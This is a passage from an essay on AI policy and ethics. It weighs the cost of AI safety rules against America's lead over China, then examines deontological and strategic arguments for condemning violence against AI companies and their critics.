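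He was thinking of laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. As he describes them, they make the largest developers publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if the answer is yes. He estimated the cost as follows:

1. Two non-profits that do similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work at higher salaries.
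2. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth.
3. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay. They suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs.
4. The next round of demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

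Alexander estimated that America had about a ten-to-one advantage over China in computing power. If safety rules make each training run 2% more expensive, the advantage falls to about 9.8 to one. He compared this with selling China advanced chips, which he thought could reduce the advantage to about two to one. Some of the loudest critics of safety rules supported those sales.

He even doubted that the rules would slow America down relative to China. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect their models' weights, which should make theft harder, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. Modest rules might also prevent an accident that would lead a frightened government to impose much harsher ones. He conceded that stronger rules could matter later, perhaps in the 2030s, if China solves its chip shortage by then.

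A reply on the blog Strange Loop Canon, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepts most of these points but rejects the conclusion. It mainly objects that a budget doesn't measure how much rules slow an organisation down. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of its 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but it slows the business by far more than that, though the reply grants that Facebook must think the department is worth it. Rules also tend to grow, as financial regulation did after 2008. And China may not remain content to follow. Alexander thought that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, but the head of DeepSeek does, and the Chinese government can redirect money quickly when it changes its mind.

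The point about Facebook is a good one, but Alexander had already allowed for some of it. His 1% figure is ten times the direct cost of the tests because the people he asked mentioned complexity and delay. They may have guessed too low, and he doesn't say how many people he asked.

Suppose both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed, and American rules slow only American developers. China's open-weight models trail by 93 days on Raschka's latest count, much less than the one to two years Alexander assumed. A steady 2% slowdown would still take nearly 13 years to close that gap. A 10% slowdown would take about two and a half years, and a 25% slowdown about one. Any spillover from American to Chinese developers would lengthen these periods.

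So Alexander's conclusion holds even if he was wrong by a factor of two or three, but probably not if he was wrong by a factor of ten. It also applies only to rules about as light as the ones he considered. A law that made every American company stop for two months would use up about two-thirds of those 93 days by itself.

The reply concludes that everything depends on which future we are in. It splits five uncertainties, such as how hard alignment is and how fast China catches up, into four levels each, which gives 1,024 possible worlds. Its writer asked Claude to assign probabilities to them and doesn't claim the result is accurate. Its more useful advice is to discuss particular rules instead of arguing for or against "safety regulation".

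Strange Loop Canon also raises the concern that brilliant young researchers will avoid companies with a lot of compliance work. But one reader said that many strong researchers he knew had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or universities, including some who had never followed AI safety. If that is common, a reputation for care helps a company hire, and a rule that makes its rivals more careful might even take away that advantage.

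### What the argument leaves out

Someone can therefore oppose attacks on careful developers and support many lawful limits without contradiction. A deeper problem is that the argument gives a reason not to harm people only if harming them would help someone more careless. It doesn't cover a careless developer's employees, critics of the industry, or people who don't build AI at all, such as the Indianapolis councillor whose home someone shot at in April 2026. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz quotes one critic of the industry, Gary Marcus, as saying that an investor had called for violence against him. Such a call is wrong for reasons unrelated to who leads the AI race.

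People who make strategic arguments against violence don't conclude that attacks on careless companies would be fine. In 2025, when a former leader of a protest group disappeared after hinting at violence against OpenAI, Krueger, a harsh critic of AI companies, phoned them to warn their security teams. He evidently thought their employees should be safe whether or not they were careful.

Mowshowitz holds, without exception, that violence would be immoral even if it worked. Philosophers call this kind of reason deontological, meaning that it rests on a duty rather than on expected results. It doesn't depend on any of the four premises and covers every possible victim, and new evidence about which company tests its models best can't weaken it.

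*Terrorism is bad actually* mentions "the obvious deontological reason" in passing and spends more time on the social contract that leaves force to the state. Under that contract, someone without money or physical power can take a huge corporation or the government to court and have a good chance of winning if the facts are on their side. The essay acknowledges that some people who resorted to violence were correct to think they were fighting evil. But because everyone thinks their own cause is the exception, the rule against private violence has to apply to them too.

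One reader objected that democratic institutions hardly matter to a person who expects AI to kill everyone soon. This is a fair point against relying on the social contract alone, since a contract is worth less to people who think it is about to end. But the duty not to kill is owed to the victim now, whatever happens later. The prediction could also be wrong.

Yudkowsky based his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* on that possibility. He suggests that evolution gave people a tendency to believe they are seizing power for the good of the group when they are serving themselves, which he calls running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, a strong feeling that a terrible act would benefit everyone is poor evidence that it would. People therefore need rules that hold even when breaking them looks beneficial, and one of his examples is "do not murder even for the good of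 the tribe".

This is awkward for the argument about careful developers, because that argument leads people to work out who would gain from an attack. On Yudkowsky's view, someone who did this for a particular company and concluded that violence was justified should distrust their reasoning. His rule is most useful in such cases, where the strategic argument no longer counts against violence.

He admits that his rule is still about consequences "at one meta-level up". He thinks people should refuse to reason from ends to means because such reasoning has gone so badly. He wouldn't apply the same rule to a society of AIs that could accurately estimate the results of their actions. Someone who thinks murder is wrong in itself will find this an odd reason not to kill, but in practice the rule forbids the same acts.

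Both the social contract and Yudkowsky's treaty allow governments to use force. Yudkowsky thinks that if diplomacy failed, states should be willing to bomb an illegal data centre to uphold a worldwide ban. Some critics say this commits him to approving of private violence too. He answers that the force of a well-run state is predictable and avoidable. People can learn the rules and stay safe by following them, which they can't do if any stranger might attack them for reasons of his own.

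A commenter on the essay accepted the value of predictable force but denied that only states can provide it. Parliament fought Charles I in the name of laws that the king was breaking, and many governments use violence capriciously. Yudkowsky limits his claim to states that function well. The exception for states that function badly has little to do with the attacks of 2026, because people in California or Quebec who fear AI can vote, sue, march and publish, and no court or parliament had authorized one man to throw a firebomb at another's house.

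### Condemnations that sound conditional

A condemnation that mentions only bad results can sound as if the speaker would approve of violence that worked. *Rejecting Violence* is open to this complaint because it addresses people who judge acts by their consequences, and none of its eighteen points is that killing is wrong. It warns in one point that damage to AI infrastructure could spread to hospitals and cause deaths, but then turns immediately to the public outrage, which would make the safety movement lose its remaining sympathy.

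Mowshowitz describes critics who hear someone say that violence is ineffective and conclude that this person would use it if it worked. If the speaker adds that it is also immoral, they complain that he didn't say he would still condemn it if it were effective. Mowshowitz calls this perhaps the worst argument of all, and compares it to asking a partner "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and then being angry at having had to ask. He thinks speakers needn't spell out what almost everyone already accepts.

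Mowshowitz also describes the opposite taunt, that people who really believed AI might kill everyone would be violent, so peaceful people who claim to believe it must be insincere. Together, the two accusations leave a worried person with no acceptable answer. He replies that some people want to do only what is moral and others only what is effective, and higher stakes don't change what either group should do.

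Yudkowsky has another reason to argue from results. He could tell the people who taunt him that those who fear extinction may be good people with morals, but he expects many of them not to believe it. They can accept the answer "it would not work" without trusting anyone's character. That answer may also persuade a desperate person who has already decided that the stakes override ordinary morality and would ignore an appeal to duty.

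This defends the speakers well, but it is a weaker defence of a case that relies only on strategy. Strategic claims can be disputed on factual grounds. When Yudkowsky wrote that nonviolent movements succeed more often, a commenter replied that successful violent movements tend to hide or excuse their violence, so the statistics may mislead. Another commenter, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80% confident that violent ones don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. Krueger notes that the best-known research on the subject, by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers campaigns for independence or regime change, which are quite unlike a campaign about one technology.

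The same thing could happen to the argument about careful developers, whose second premise is already uncertain. If a reader has heard only that attacks would help careless companies, and then decides that all the companies are equally careless, the argument gives them no reason not to hurt people.
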